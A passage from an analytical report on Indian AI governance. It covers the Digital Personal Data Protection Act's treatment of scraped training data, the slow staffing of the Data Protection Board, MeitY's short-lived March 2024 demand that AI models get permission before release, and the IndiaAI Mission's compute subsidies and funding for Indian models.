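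The government may also free start-ups from several duties, including the duty to give notice. During the first five years after the Act commences, it may use section 17(5) to exempt any class of companies from any provision. Burman notes that the Act sets no criteria for these exemptions and no limit on how long they can last. The government could therefore relax the data law for AI laboratories it wanted to attract, without going back to Parliament.

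### Training a model on scraped web pages

Suppose a company in Bengaluru copies ten million Indian web pages to train a chatbot, and three of them mention a woman called Meera.

Meera wrote the first page herself, a blog post about living with diabetes. The Act does not apply to personal data that people have made public themselves, and one of its illustrations is a person who blogs her views. The company may use the post without asking her, although she wrote it for other patients and never thought about AI. The second page is a public register that lists her as a company director. The Act does not cover that information either if the law requires someone to publish it.

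The third page is a post by her cousin mentioning that Meera has been in hospital. Meera did not publish this and no law required her cousin to, so the Act applies. The company needs her consent, but it has no realistic way of asking her or the millions of other people in its dataset. It can't rely on the legitimate use for data that people provide voluntarily, because Meera didn't give it the data.

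These pages would be hard for a web crawler to distinguish. It copies the text but usually can't identify who first made a fact public or whether they had a legal duty to do so. The company could filter out most pages that name people, which would make its model somewhat worse, or it could look for another exemption.

The exemption most likely to apply is the one for "research, archiving or statistical purposes". The Act does not define research or reserve it for universities. The company would argue that training extracts statistical patterns from text and does not involve making decisions about Meera. The rules would also require the company to use only the data it needs, make reasonable efforts to keep that data accurate, and secure it. But a commercial chatbot does not fit the usual idea of research. The exemption also fails if anyone is to use the data for a decision about a particular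 person. If a bank used the chatbot to assess Meera's loan application, and the chatbot's answer drew on her stay in hospital, the company's argument would look much weaker.

The company's position is plausible but risky, and the Governance Guidelines leave the use of public personal data in training for further discussion. Copyright in the pages raises a separate legal problem.

The rights to see, correct and erase data apply only where Meera consented to its use or provided it voluntarily. Oddly, she could therefore use the right to erasure against a company that had asked her permission, but not against one that never asked. She could still complain that the second company had no lawful ground for using her data, first to the company itself and then to the Data Protection Board, which enforces the Act. The maximum penalty for violations outside the more serious categories is Rs 50 crore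 (500 million rupees), according to PIB, the government's press office.

If the company trained its model in California, the Act would apply only if the processing was connected with offering goods or services to people in India. That would probably cover a chatbot with Indian users. It would not cover a foreign company that scraped Indians' photographs to build a facial recognition system and sold it only abroad. The final Act leaves out foreign companies that profile people in India, though the 2018 draft would have covered them, and so would the November 2022 draft, according to PRS Legislative Research's *The Draft Digital Personal Data Protection Bill, 2022*.

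### A law that starts in stages

None of these duties applied in December 2026. Future of Privacy Forum's *The Digital Personal Data Protection Act of India, Explained* contrasts the Act with the GDPR, which gave companies a fixed two years to prepare. The Indian government could choose when each section took effect, and it set no start dates for more than two years.

In September 2023 Chandrasekhar promised to finish the rules and the Board's appointments within 30 days, according to IAPP's *India DPDPA rules, Data Protection Board appointees imminent* (2023). He said data breaches in the meantime would "get accumulated" for the Board to handle later. It is hard to see how the Board could have done so, since the duty to prevent breaches was not yet in force. MeitY published draft rules only in January 2025. That September the Delhi High Court (2025) heard that the government had still not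 brought the Act into force.

MeitY issued the final rules in November 2025 after receiving 6,915 comments, according to *DPDP Rules 2025 + Data Protection Board* (2025). The sections that create the Data Protection Board took effect immediately, as did an amendment to the Right to Information Act, the law that lets citizens request government records. Scroll's *Centre notifies Digital Personal Data Protection Rules 2025* reports that the amendment bars the release of personal information about public officials even where disclosure would serve a larger public interest.

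The second stage came a year later, in November 2026, and covered "consent managers", companies that help people give, review and withdraw consent in one place. Almost everything else starts in May 2027, including the consent rules, the research exemption, the duties of the largest data holders and most of the Board's power to impose penalties.

In 2026 MeitY proposed to start naming significant data fiduciaries immediately instead of waiting until 2027, according to Mondaq's *MeitY plans to cut short DPDP compliance timeline*. The government also issued an order on audits and on consent for children and people with disabilities, which India Briefing's *DPDP Order 2026 Clarifies Consent and Data Audit Requirements in India* (2026) summarises. But the general compliance deadline is still May 2027. Business Standard's *SBI aims for DPDP compliance by December, ahead of May 2027 deadline* (2026)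 reports that by September 2026 the State Bank of India, the country's largest lender, had bought the software and hardware it needed and hoped to comply by December.

### The Data Protection Board

The Board is a useful test of regulatory capacity because the government designed it to need little of it. The Authority in the 2019 bill would have written regulations and supervised companies continuously, but the Board can do neither. It waits for a complaint, a report of a data breach or a reference from the government or a court, holds an inquiry, and can then impose a penalty of up to Rs 250 crore (about $30 million in 2023). Its members don't need to write rules for AI, but they may well have to judge whether training a model counts as research.

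The Union government appoints the Data Protection Board's chairperson and four other members from names recommended by two committees. The committee for the chairperson has three senior officials and two outside experts, whom the government also picks. The committee for the other members has two officials and two experts, and MeitY's top civil servant chairs it. Members serve for two years and can be reappointed.

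Surya objects to the Board members' short, renewable terms. Members of the Competition Commission, by comparison, serve for five years. A member who wants a second term has a reason not to upset the people who decide on it, and the Supreme Court made the same point about tribunals in 2019. The danger is greater here because the Act also applies to the state, so the Board may have to penalise a ministry for losing citizens' data while its members hope the government will reappoint them.

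The government's answer is that the Board is independent by law. Section 28 says so, and MeitY called the Board an "independent adjudicatory authority" when it advertised the jobs, according to MYND Integrated Solutions' *Data Protection Board of India*. The government also can't cut members' pay during their term or remove them without a hearing, and anyone who loses a case can appeal to an existing tribunal. These protections would help a member whom the government wanted to punish, but they would do little to keep a member independent if that member hoped to be reappointed. A five-year term without renewal would have avoided that problem.

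The Board also depends on the government for staff and money. It needs the government's approval to hire, and under the rules its officers come on loan, mostly from government bodies, for up to five years. *DPDP Rules 2025 + Data Protection Board* gives its budget as Rs 5 crore for 2025–26, later cut to Rs 2 crore, and Rs 10 crore for 2026–27. The chairperson's salary is Rs 450,000 a month and each other member's is Rs 400,000, so salaries for a full Board of five would come to about Rs 2.5 crore a year. That would leave about Rs 7.5 crore of the 2026–27 budget for all other expenses, including the staff who investigate complaints in a country of 1.4 billion people.

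The Data Protection Board of India has no members yet, so it has decided no cases. In December 2025 Krishnan described the preparations for the Board in Gupta's *Groundwork underway for Data Protection Board; online infrastructure ready, says IT Secretary*. MeitY invited applications on 6 May 2026 and gave candidates 30 days. On 14 November the government had not finalised any appointments, an official said in Hindustan Times' *Six months on, Data Protection Board of India still without chairperson, members* (2026). The same day, the ministry announced that companies could apply to the Board to become consent managers and that the Board would assess them, IANS reported in *Personal data protection* (2026).

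LiveLaw's *Compliance Without Court* notes that the main penalties start only in May 2027, but treats the lack of a working Board as the larger worry. An empty Board may do little damage before then because companies have few duties to break, but new members will need time to hire investigators and learn to run an inquiry, and a year of that time has already passed.

Ministers seem to have been in no hurry to set up a body that could fine both the companies they were courting and their own departments. A shortage of money or qualified people does not explain the delay well, because the government had set aside enough for the salaries and waited almost six months after creating the Board before it advertised the posts. The delay is already affecting people with complaints. When a user challenged a social network's changes to its data protection procedures, the Madhya Pradesh High Court sent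 the complaint to the Board and asked for a reasoned order, according to the law firm Khurana & Khurana. Chaudhary (2026), in *India's Data Protection Board*, found that other courts were also referring people to the Board, which at the time had no members to hear them.

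## The March 2024 demand for permission to release AI models, and its withdrawal

By late 2023 the promised Digital India Act had not appeared and the new data law was not in force, so when AI caused a public scandal, the quickest thing MeitY could do was write a letter. It wrote several that winter. In one dated 1 March 2024, it told internet companies to get the government's explicit permission before offering "under-testing" or "unreliable" AI models to Indian users. It dropped the demand two weeks later.

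### The deepfake advisories

The winter's first scandals were about deepfakes, which are video, images or sound forged with AI to seem real. In November 2023 Vaishnaw announced that he would write regulations specifically against them. There was still no draft by late December, according to JURIST's *India government issues advisory to combat deepfakes on social media platforms* (2023), although Delhi police had arrested four people over one incident.

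MeitY relied on the existing IT Rules instead. According to *The Many Questions About India's New AI Advisory* (Sinha, 2024), in November the ministry asked the largest social networks to take down a deepfake within 24 hours of a complaint from the person it harmed, and made their safe harbour depend on doing so. Chandrasekhar also met the companies privately. He wanted them to keep reminding users what they could not post, and said he would issue directions if they refused. Dawn reported that, according to one person with knowledge of the meeting, he called the demand "non-negotiable".

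On 26 December MeitY followed up with an advisory. The ministry did not release the full text, but Chandrasekhar summarised it for Parliament in MeitY's *Regulating AI and Deepfakes* (2024). MeitY told platforms to warn users about prohibited content at registration and at every login, to find and remove misinformation and impersonation, including deepfakes, and to stop carrying advertisements for illegal loan and betting apps. It gave them a week to comply and report back. Two months later it was still unclear whether any had sent a report, according to Hindustan Times' *Under-testing AI models must get govt permission before deployment*.

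Chandrasekhar gave that summary on 2 February 2024, in reply to an MP who had asked whether the government proposed to regulate AI and deepfakes. He described India's existing rules and announced nothing new. On 14 February he told Hindustan Times that the government would not amend the IT Rules on deepfakes before the general election that spring. He said it might amend them to deal with biased algorithms if the Digital India Act took too long, but in its "third term", which assumed it would win the election. So two weeks before MeitY's demand for permission to release AI models, its junior minister was planning to leave new rules until after the vote.

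### Gemini's answer about the prime minister

About a week after that interview, a journalist asked Gemini, Google's chatbot, whether Narendra Modi was a fascist. The Reuters Institute's *AI deepfakes, bad laws* quotes Gemini as replying that he had been "accused of implementing policies some experts have characterised as fascist". The journalist posted screenshots on X and alleged bias, because Gemini had given no clear answer to the same question about Donald Trump and Volodymyr Zelensky.

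On 23 February Chandrasekhar replied on X that the Gemini responses were "direct violations" of Rule 3(1)(b) and of several provisions of the criminal code (Deccan Herald, 2024). He tagged Google and his own ministry. The government was about to send Google a formal notice, according to afaqs!'s *Centre to send notice to Google regarding Gemini's 'illegal' responses*.

His legal claim was doubtful. Rule 3(1)(b) covers what a platform lets its users post, and no user had posted this answer until the journalist shared it. Hindustan Times could not tell which of the rule's eleven categories of prohibited content applied to the answer. "Misinformation" is the obvious candidate, but Gemini had reported an accusation that people really had made.

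Google said it had worked quickly to address the issue and that Gemini "may not always be reliable" on current events and politics, the South China Morning Post reported. By the time of the March advisory, Gemini was responding to the question about Modi by suggesting a Google search.

That did not satisfy the ministers. On 26 February Vaishnaw said that "racial biases and many other biases will not be tolerated". Chandrasekhar said companies could not use the Indian consumer "as a guinea pig", though they could probably do so in some other countries.

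Hindustan Times also put the question to Krutrim, a chatbot from the Indian company Ola. Krutrim responded that its knowledge of the topic was limited, although it gave detailed answers to similar questions about Xi Jinping and Adolf Hitler.

### What MeitY asked for on 1 March

A scientist who headed MeitY's cyber law group signed the two-page advisory, *Due diligence by Intermediaries / Platforms under the Information Technology Act, 2000* (2024). In it, MeitY complained that intermediaries and platforms were failing in their due diligence, then "advised" all of them to take several steps.

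They were to ensure that AI on their services did not let users post or share unlawful content, as defined in Rule 3(1)(b), or otherwise break the IT Act. This went a little further than the rule, which requires only reasonable efforts. The law blog IPRMENTLAW questioned whether a chatbot company would be at fault as soon as a user typed an unlawful prompt, which the company can't fully control.

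They were also to ensure that their systems did not "permit any bias or discrimination or threaten the integrity of the electoral process". MeitY allowed no margin for error here and did not define bias. Neither bias nor electoral integrity appears by name in Rule 3(1)(b). Tripathy doubted that anyone could comply fully. She noted that nouns in most Indian languages have a grammatical gender, so a model may write about a man or a woman where the user wanted neither, and that some biases emerge only after people start using a system. IPRMENTLAW asked whether an accurate fact about a politician could count as a threat to the election.

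The next clause required platforms to have the "explicit permission of the Government of India" to use "under-testing / unreliable" AI models, software or algorithms, or to offer them to users on the "Indian Internet". Platforms also had to label such models with a warning that their output might be wrong, and could choose to tell users this through a "consent popup".

Another clause repeated an existing duty to tell users that they could lose their accounts, or face punishment, for dealing in unlawful material.

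If a company's software could produce text, sound or pictures that might serve as misinformation or a deepfake, MeitY also advised the company to label them or embed a permanent, unique identifier in them. The identifier was meant to show that the material was computer-generated and whose software made it, or to identify the user and the "creator or first originator" of the deepfake. MeitY did not say what kind of label or watermark it would accept.

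Finally, MeitY warned of prosecution for breaches of the Act or the Rules. It "requested" immediate compliance and gave companies 15 days to report on the steps they had taken.

The permission clause left out almost everything a company would need to know to comply. Suppose a start-up in Pune adapts an existing language model to answer farmers' questions about pests, and the chatbot occasionally recommends the wrong dose of pesticide. Every chatbot is unreliable to some degree, but MeitY did not say how many wrong answers made a model unreliable or what testing would make it reliable. It did not name an office to receive applications, provide a form, set a deadline for decisions or establish an appeal process. It was also unclear whether the start-up was covered at all, because neither the IT Act nor the IT Rules define "platform".

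The clause was also very broad. It covered "software(s) or algorithm(s)" as well as AI models, so a search engine's spelling correction could have needed permission. MeitY also referred to "use" and "availability", not only to new releases, so a literal reading could include ChatGPT, which Indians had already been using for more than a year.

### From the demand to its replacement

Chandrasekhar defended the advisory at first. On 2 March he said that nobody could "escape accountability by apologising later", according to Rediff's *India Mandates AI Approval, Labeling*. Grover's (2024) *Govt nod, user consent must for GenAI models* reported that he told the Financial Express the advisory signalled the future of India's regulatory and legislative framework. It listed Gemini, ChatGPT and Krutrim among the services that would need permission.

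Start-up founders protested. Aravind Srinivas, the chief executive of the AI search company Perplexity, called the demand a "bad move by India" on X. Others objected that only giant companies could afford the testing and the wait for approval, during which a start-up could run out of money. Critics also called the demand a return to the "licence raj", the system of permits that controlled much of Indian industry until the reforms of 1991.

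On 4 March, Chandrasekhar narrowed the demand in a post on X. Only "significant" and large platforms had to ask for permission, he wrote, and start-ups did not, according to Lokmat Times' *AI Startups Don't Need To Seek MeitY Permission Before Launch* (2024). In a second post that day, he argued that companies that put "lab level" AI on the public internet were already liable for the harm it caused, and could protect themselves by asking the government first. He blamed the "noise and confusion" on people who he said should know better.

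Vaishnaw gave a third version that day, saying the advisory was not binding and was aimed at social media companies, according to the law firm AZB & Partners' *MeitY Revises AI Advisory, Does Away with Government Permission Requirement* (2024). He seems to have meant "significant social media intermediaries", the IT Rules' term for social networks with more than five million registered users in India. ChatGPT is not a social network, so on this reading the demand no longer applied to it.

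By that Monday evening, the ministers were describing a compulsory approval for everybody as non-binding advice to a few large companies, although the text had not changed. Officials repeated this explanation over the next ten days while lawyers published notes on what the advisory might mean. In the same fortnight, the Cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission, which would spend public money on the start-ups that had just protested.

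MeitY issued a replacement on the evening of Friday 15 March, the day before the companies' reports were due, going by the deadline in Lexplosion's *MEITY publishes revised Advisory on deployment of AI models by intermediaries*. The Election Commission announced the dates of the general election on 16 March. The Hans India's *Relief for IT platforms!* noted that voting would run in seven phases from 19 April, with results on 4 June.

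### The two advisories compared

The table compares MeitY's 1 March text with the 15 March text, as AZB & Partners analysed it and newspapers quoted it.

| Subject | 1 March 2024 | 15 March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Addressed to | All intermediaries and platforms | The same |
| Unlawful content | Content under Rule 3(1)(b), and breaches of the IT Act | The same, plus breaches of any other law in force |
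| Bias and elections | No bias, discrimination or threat to the electoral process | The same |
| Under-tested or unreliable models | Explicit government permission, and a label | A label only |
| Telling users that output may be wrong | Consent pop-up suggested | Pop-up or an equivalent |
| Synthetic content | Label or permanent identifier, which could reach back to the "first originator" | Label or permanent identifier, which must also identify anyone who alters the content |
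| Report to MeitY | Within 15 days | None |
| Start of compliance | Immediately | Immediately |
| Warning of prosecution | Yes | Yes |

Instead of requiring permission, MeitY wrote that such models should reach Indian users "only after appropriately labelling the possible inherent fallibility or unreliability of the output", according to Deccan Herald (2024). The clause also covered "further development on such models", which would seem to include the Pune start-up's adapted chatbot. A sentence under the chat box might well be enough to comply. ChatGPT already had one, though IPRMENTLAW was not sure it counted as equivalent to a pop-up.

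The second advisory dropped the controversial demand for permission but was slightly stricter elsewhere. Some accounts exaggerate how much stricter it was. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, wrote that MeitY had expanded the consequences of non-compliance, but the first advisory already included the threat of prosecution.

Accounts also conflict on whether the second advisory kept the phrase "first originator". Lexplosion's paraphrase includes it, but MyInd's *Indian government withdraws advisory mandating approval for new AI products* (2024) reports that MeitY removed it. MyInd is probably right, because it quotes the new wording, about identifying the "user or computer resource" that made a change, and Udayavani gives the same wording. Lexplosion's version follows the first advisory almost phrase for phrase.

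A more important disagreement is over who had to comply. MeitY sent the second advisory to eight services. Business Today's *New advisory of MeitY* (2024) lists them as Meta's Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, the social networks Twitter, Snap and ShareChat, Google (with YouTube) because of Gemini, and Microsoft (with LinkedIn) because of OpenAI. MeitY had also sent them the 1 March advisory. The choice of recipients shows whom MeitY had in mind, but it did not limit the advisories' scope, since both were addressed to all intermediaries and platforms. AZB & Partners point out that MeitY had two weeks to write the ministers' exemptions into the second version but included none. A start-up with a chatbot could therefore cite a minister's post on X exempting it from the first advisory, but had nothing in writing about the second.

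Mondaq's *AI In The Spotlight* (2024) goes further and states that the approval requirement survived for those eight companies. This is almost certainly a mistake, because the second advisory replaced the first entirely and substituted a labelling clause that applied to everyone for the permission clause. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued advisory concerning Due Diligence by Intermediaries under the Information Technology Act* also records the permission measure as revoked on 15 March. Mondaq's article seems to have merged the new text with Chandrasekhar's earlier statement that only large platforms needed permission.

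### Whether MeitY had the power

An advisory can't create a legal duty, as Vaishnaw conceded within three days. The dispute was over whether the permission clause could be based on an existing duty.

MeitY could present most of the advisory as an explanation of existing duties. Rule 3 already requires a social network to make reasonable efforts to stop users from posting forged videos. If the network adds an image generator, MeitY could fairly say that this duty covers videos made with the new tool. Tripathy read most of the second advisory this way.

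The clause would have required a platform to get permission before offering an AI model at all, even if no user had done anything wrong. This is a licence, and a government normally needs a statute to require one. Tripathy found no such power in the IT Act and called the clause arguably an overreach. Sinha noted that MeitY had cited no provision that would let it demand prior approval. JSA (2024) mentioned Rule 13 of the IT Rules, which lets MeitY give guidance to publishers, but doubted that the rule extended to governing AI.

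The government's best answer was Chandrasekhar's argument that permission protected companies. On this view, companies were already liable for what their experimental models did, and MeitY was offering them a way to reduce that liability, not imposing a licence. But Sinha asked what law allowed a ministry to protect a company that had broken the criminal code, and why start-ups, which are least able to withstand a prosecution, should be excluded. Neither minister seems to have replied. MeitY's wording also weakens Chandrasekhar's argument, since the ministry had written that release "must" have permission.

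The advisory's legal basis was also uncertain. Sinha counted 17 petitions in Indian courts against the IT Rules themselves. The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, said the Rules do not expressly include AI models among intermediaries and thought companies might challenge the advisory in court. MeitY withdrew the clause before any judge ruled on it.

MeitY had a less drastic model to copy. In October 2023 President Biden had ordered American developers to share safety test results with their government, without creating a licence, as Tripathy pointed out. MeitY could have used its 15-day report to ask the eight companies how they tested their models. A company could have answered in a few pages, and MeitY might have learned something about a subject on which it had little information.

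### Why MeitY dropped the demand

Industry protest best explains the withdrawal. Founders objected to the permission requirement, and MeitY then dropped it while keeping most of the rest. At the time, The Indian Express' *Centre scraps requirement to seek its nod before launching 'untested' AI* attributed the change to "intense backlash", and the law firm Saraf and Partners wrote that the backlash had forced the government to act.

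Chandrasekhar exempted start-ups on 4 March, which gave the loudest protesters what they wanted. Their protests therefore do not easily explain why MeitY dropped the demand for Google and Meta as well, eleven days later.

Part of the answer may be that the exemption gave start-ups little protection. A post on X has no legal force, and an investor's lawyer would have wanted something binding. The exemption also would not have helped a start-up that builds its product on a large company's model. If Google had to wait for permission to release a new Gemini in India, so would every Indian company that planned to use it. Alternatively, the large companies may have lobbied for themselves. Nachiappan (2024) writes in *India's Nimble AI Approach* that foreign technology firms took "sharp umbrage" at the advisory. If they complained, they did so mostly in private, so it is hard to say how much they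 influenced the withdrawal.

The permission requirement's weak legal basis helps explain why MeitY dropped it so easily. MeitY could not have enforced it directly, and a court case might have weakened its other advisories. But legal caution does not seem to have been the main motive, because MeitY would then have cut more. In the same revision, it extended the content clause to every law in force and kept the ban on bias, which has no clear basis in the Rules either.

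Limited capacity can't explain the change alone, because India was no better able to test models on 1 March than on 15 March. But it does mean that the demand could not have lasted in practice. Eventually a company would have asked where to apply, and MeitY would have had to invent a procedure or admit that there wasn't one. The question was likely to come up with the reports due on 16 March. The withdrawal came one day earlier, which suggests a connection but doesn't prove one.

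The election explains the demand much better than its withdrawal. Krishnan, the ministry's top civil servant, said MeitY had issued the advisory mainly because AI tools gave different results in different territories, which could become a significant concern before the vote, according to Mondaq. The clause on electoral integrity and the anger over an answer about the prime minister also suggest that the election was a motive. The Internet Governance Project saw the demand as an attempt to gain control over foreign technology companies in an election year. It noted that Krutrim had also given many false and invented answers at launch but had attracted much less attention than Gemini.

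That comparison is fair but not conclusive, because Krutrim was new and small, and none of its reported errors insulted the head of government. The ministers' anger may have had more to do with Modi than with Google being a foreign company.

The election does not seem to have been driving policy in mid-March, though, because MeitY gave up its most powerful control over chatbots five weeks before polling began. It may have wanted to end the row before the Election Commission's announcement, after which a code of conduct limits how a government may use its office during the campaign. The only evidence for this is that the withdrawal came a day before the announcement. MeitY also left the electoral clause unchanged, so it was still worried about the vote.

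Among outside events, Gemini's embarrassing answer is the most likely trigger for the demand. On 14 February, Chandrasekhar intended to leave new rules until after the election. He changed course after Gemini's answer, although the election date had not moved. It is harder to assess whether the wish for investment led to the withdrawal. Funding Indian AI companies while making them ask permission to release their models would have been awkward, but ministers explained the withdrawal as a clarification, not as a way to win investors.

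### Nimble or improvised

Nachiappan considers the episode a success. In his account, the government saw that its demand would hurt innovation and corrected it within two weeks, leaving companies to regulate themselves while keeping "the hammer" within reach. IAPP was also fairly positive, calling the ministry's approach "rather balanced".

Governments often defend bad rules for years, but India withdrew its March 2024 demand for permission to release AI models before it had done much visible damage. If Parliament had put the same requirement in a statute, removing it would have taken another bill.

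But policymakers need some way of learning if they are to be nimble, and it's hard to find one here. MeitY did not consult publicly on the permission clause before it sent the advisory. Within one day, the two ministers then described the clause as a demand on large platforms, as a form of protection and as non-binding advice. Chandrasekhar had presented the text as a sign of the legislation to come, which makes it seem less like an experiment. The replacement also looks hurried. MeitY said it was issued in "suppression" of the old advisory, where Indian officials would normally write "supersession".

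Nachiappan also argues that regulatory confusion has not put off investors, and cites the chipmaker Nvidia's partnerships with Reliance and Tata. Nvidia announced them in September 2023, six months before the advisory, so they can't show how investors reacted to it.

Sinha draws a closer comparison, to the draft national encryption policy that the government published in 2015, withdrew within a month and blamed on a junior officer. He called the 2024 advisory similarly "ill-conceived and poorly drafted", but said that this time the minister was annoyed instead of sorry. The government's approach is better described as improvisation, although the government deserves credit for withdrawing the demand quickly.

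MeitY stood by the second advisory, issued on 15 March. Later in 2024 it cited that advisory in another one telling platforms to remove illegal content promptly, as Mondaq reported. But when MPs asked that July how the government was regulating AI, the new junior minister, Jitin Prasada, mentioned the IT Rules, the data protection law and an advisory group on AI regulation, and left out both March advisories (MeitY's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024)). The request to label synthetic content lasted longest, remaining advice until the ministry made labels binding in February 2026.

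Several facts that would help to settle the causes are still not public, including whether any company applied for permission, what the ministry told it, and what Google, Meta and Microsoft said to officials between 4 and 15 March. The most useful would be the date somebody first wrote the permission clause. Officials had been discussing algorithmic bias for the Digital India Act since at least January, so they could have drafted the part of the advisory on bias before anyone asked Gemini about Modi. If the permission clause was also in a draft before 23 February, Gemini's answer only hastened a plan the ministry already had. If an official added the clause in the last week of February, Gemini's answer caused the policy on releasing AI models that India held for two weeks.

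## The IndiaAI Mission and the pursuit of investment, 2024 to 2026

The Cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission on 7 March 2024, after MeitY had demanded that AI models get permission before release but before it withdrew that demand. The programme has Rs 10,372 crore (about $1.25 billion at the time) to spend over five years. In the Press Information Bureau's *Cabinet Approves Over Rs 10,300 Crore for IndiaAI Mission* (2024), Chandrasekhar said the programme would make India "a force shaping the future of AI". He also said the money would benefit Kerala, where he was standing for Parliament.

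The Mission is run by IndiaAI, a division of the Digital India Corporation, which MeitY controls. MeitY therefore both writes India's AI rules and pays companies to build AI, and it has begun to take shares in them. Over the same period, the Union government offered tax breaks to foreign cloud companies. There is good evidence that the desire for investment shaped these subsidies, but much less evidence that it shaped the rules.

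The Mission has seven parts. The think tank IMPRI gives the budget for each, and Parliament's Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology, which oversees MeitY, lists the targets. Information on results comes mostly from the government's own statements in 2026, including an August reply to Parliament summarised in ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026).

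| Part | Five-year budget (Rs crore) | Main target | Results by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | 4,563 | 10,000 AI chips | Over 38,000 chips on offer |
| Indian AI models | 1,971 | 15 to 20 models | 20 proposals chosen, several models released |
| Start-up finance | 1,943 | 1,050 start-ups | Ten start-ups in a European programme |
| Skills | 883 | 13,500 students and 570 laboratories | 27 laboratories open |
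| Applications | 689 | 25 projects for public bodies | 20 systems in use |
| Datasets | 200 | Data units in 50 ministries and departments | Over 9,500 datasets online |
| Safe and trusted AI | 20 | An AI Safety Institute and testing tools | Institute created |

The remaining Rs 103 crore is for overheads and contingencies, so the Mission set aside five times as much for these as for safety.

### How the computing subsidy works

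Companies train and run AI models on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that can do many calculations at once. Private data centre companies, rather than the government, buy most of these chips and bid to rent them out, and the lowest bid for each type of chip sets its hourly price. Start-ups, small businesses, researchers, students and government bodies can apply to use them, and the Mission pays up to 40% of the bill.

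By October 2026, 14 companies had won places as suppliers, including Reliance's Jio Platforms and Tata Communications, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). More than three-quarters of the chips in the first round were Nvidia's H100 and H200 models. An H100 costs around Rs 140 an hour to rent. If the Pune start-up with the pest chatbot rented eight of them for a month, the bill would be about Rs 800,000, of which the start-up would pay about Rs 480,000.

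The government advertises a price of Rs 65 an hour. veda.ng, a personal website that compiles official data on the Mission, notes that this is close to the price of the most basic chips. It could also be an average after the subsidy, since a 40% subsidy would reduce the average bid of nearly Rs 115 to about Rs 69. Either way, a company training a large model pays more, because an H100 costs about Rs 84 an hour after the subsidy.

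Officials usually judge the scheme by its number of chips. PIB reported in December 2025 that India had reached 38,000, almost four times the original target. The government's February 2026 summary of the *India AI Governance Guidelines* gives a new target of 100,000. *Demand for Grants 2026-27 Analysis* (Menon, 2026) reports that the government also announced 20,000 more chips that month. But the official total was still "more than 38 thousand" in late March (News On AIR, *Total of 190 projects have been approved under India AI Mission*, 2026).

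The same month, members of the parliamentary committee complained about delays in procuring the first 10,000 chips, according to ThePrint's *MeitY failed to convince finance ministry for funds for key tech initiatives* (2026). The complaint is consistent with the official total because that total counts chips that companies have agreed to supply. The companies had committed 33,099 chips, according to a letter from IndiaAI to its suppliers that The Economic Times reported and veda.ng quotes. The Mission had assigned 12,638 of these to users, who were running only 7,418, or 22% of the chips committed.

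A senior official told Business Standard in October that there was "not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now". The suppliers had asked to sell computing time worldwide at commercial rates, and the government agreed so that the suppliers could stay profitable until Indian demand grew.

MeitY also changed the terms for the next 10,000 chips. It will buy five years of computing time from the winning bidders and pass it on to start-ups and researchers. This moves the risk of idle chips from the companies to the taxpayer. At the average earlier bid of Rs 115 an hour per chip, five years of continuous time on 10,000 chips would cost about Rs 5,000 crore, more than the Mission's entire computing budget. Users' payments would recover some of that if demand were high enough.

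### Why the money went unspent

The Mission has spent little of its money. The committee's figures are in crore of rupees, for financial years that start in April.

| Year | Original budget | Revised budget | Spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024–25 | 552 | 173 | 19 |
| 2025–26 | 2,000 | 800 | 257 by the end of December |
| 2026–27 | 1,000 | Not yet set in March 2026 | Not yet known |

MeitY asked for Rs 2,000 crore for 2026–27 and got half. The finance ministry had already cut MeitY's budget midway through the previous year because MeitY had spent so little in the first six months, and the Mission was one of the programmes that had underspent.

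According to ThePrint, MeitY blamed the time it took to set up institutions, consult and write guidelines, and said work had recently accelerated. Weak demand for chips probably contributed too, since the Mission pays its share of a bill only when somebody rents a chip. This could change quickly under the new five-year purchases.

The low spending matters for regulation because officials often cite limited capacity as a reason to regulate lightly. The ministry had money and political support, and mainly had to give the money away, but it still took two years to start. A licensing system for AI models would have been harder to run, and the companies it covered would have had less reason to cooperate. However, the government also plainly put promotion ahead of regulation. Its 2026–27 budget has Rs 1,000 crore for the Mission and Rs 10 crore for the Data Protection Board.

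### The Indian models and their terms

MeitY wanted Indian companies to build foundation models, general-purpose systems that other companies can adapt. It had received 506 proposals by the end of April 2025, according to *IndiaAI Mission selects three new start-ups*. By August 2026 it had chosen 20, of which twelve are for large models that can handle several kinds of material, such as text, images and speech, and eight are for small language models.

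The largest award, Rs 988 crore ($112 million), went to BharatGen, a consortium led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *IIT Bombay's BharatGen Leads India's Big AI Build*. BharatGen plans open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns. MeitY selected the best-known recipient, the Bengaluru start-up Sarvam, to build an open model with 120 billion parameters. Sarvam has released models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters.

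The ministry's call for proposals offered grants or computing credits, paid as a project reached its milestones. Outlook Business' *Govt May Take Equity Stake In AI model Makers* reported that the government might also take shares in the companies building the models. Developers keep the intellectual property, but MeitY official Abhishek Singh said the government would "retain full autonomy to use it for public good" (Outlook Business' *Govt Will Have Full Autonomy To Use Models Backed By IndiaAI Mission*).

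Under these terms, Sarvam reportedly rented 4,096 H100 chips for six months for Rs 247 crore, of which the Mission covered Rs 99 crore. In return, Sarvam gave the government debentures (a form of debt) that must convert into shares. As of June 2026, they were expected to become a 1–2% stake when Sarvam finished raising $300 million from investors, according to Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam Under IndiaAI Mission*.

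Inc42's *Govt To Offer 100% Compute Subsidy To Sarvam, Others For Foundational Models* had earlier reported that the state would cover the whole computing bill. The later figure of 40% is more convincing because Rs 99 crore is 40% of Rs 247 crore, and the full bill works out at about Rs 138 per chip per hour, close to the official price.

The deal looks good for the taxpayer so far. CNA's *Indian AI model developer Sarvam raises US$234 million* (2026) reported that investors valued Sarvam at $1.5 billion that month. At that price the government's shares would be worth $15–30 million, compared with a subsidy of about $11 million. The government can't collect that gain until it sells the shares, and a start-up's valuation can fall quickly.

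The funded models are not at the frontier. Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (February 2026) says that American and Chinese laboratories have the most advanced reasoning systems, and that India is concentrating on everyday uses of AI. The Chinese company DeepSeek released an open model with 671 billion parameters in December 2024, more than six times as many as Sarvam's largest model has, though size is only a rough guide to ability.

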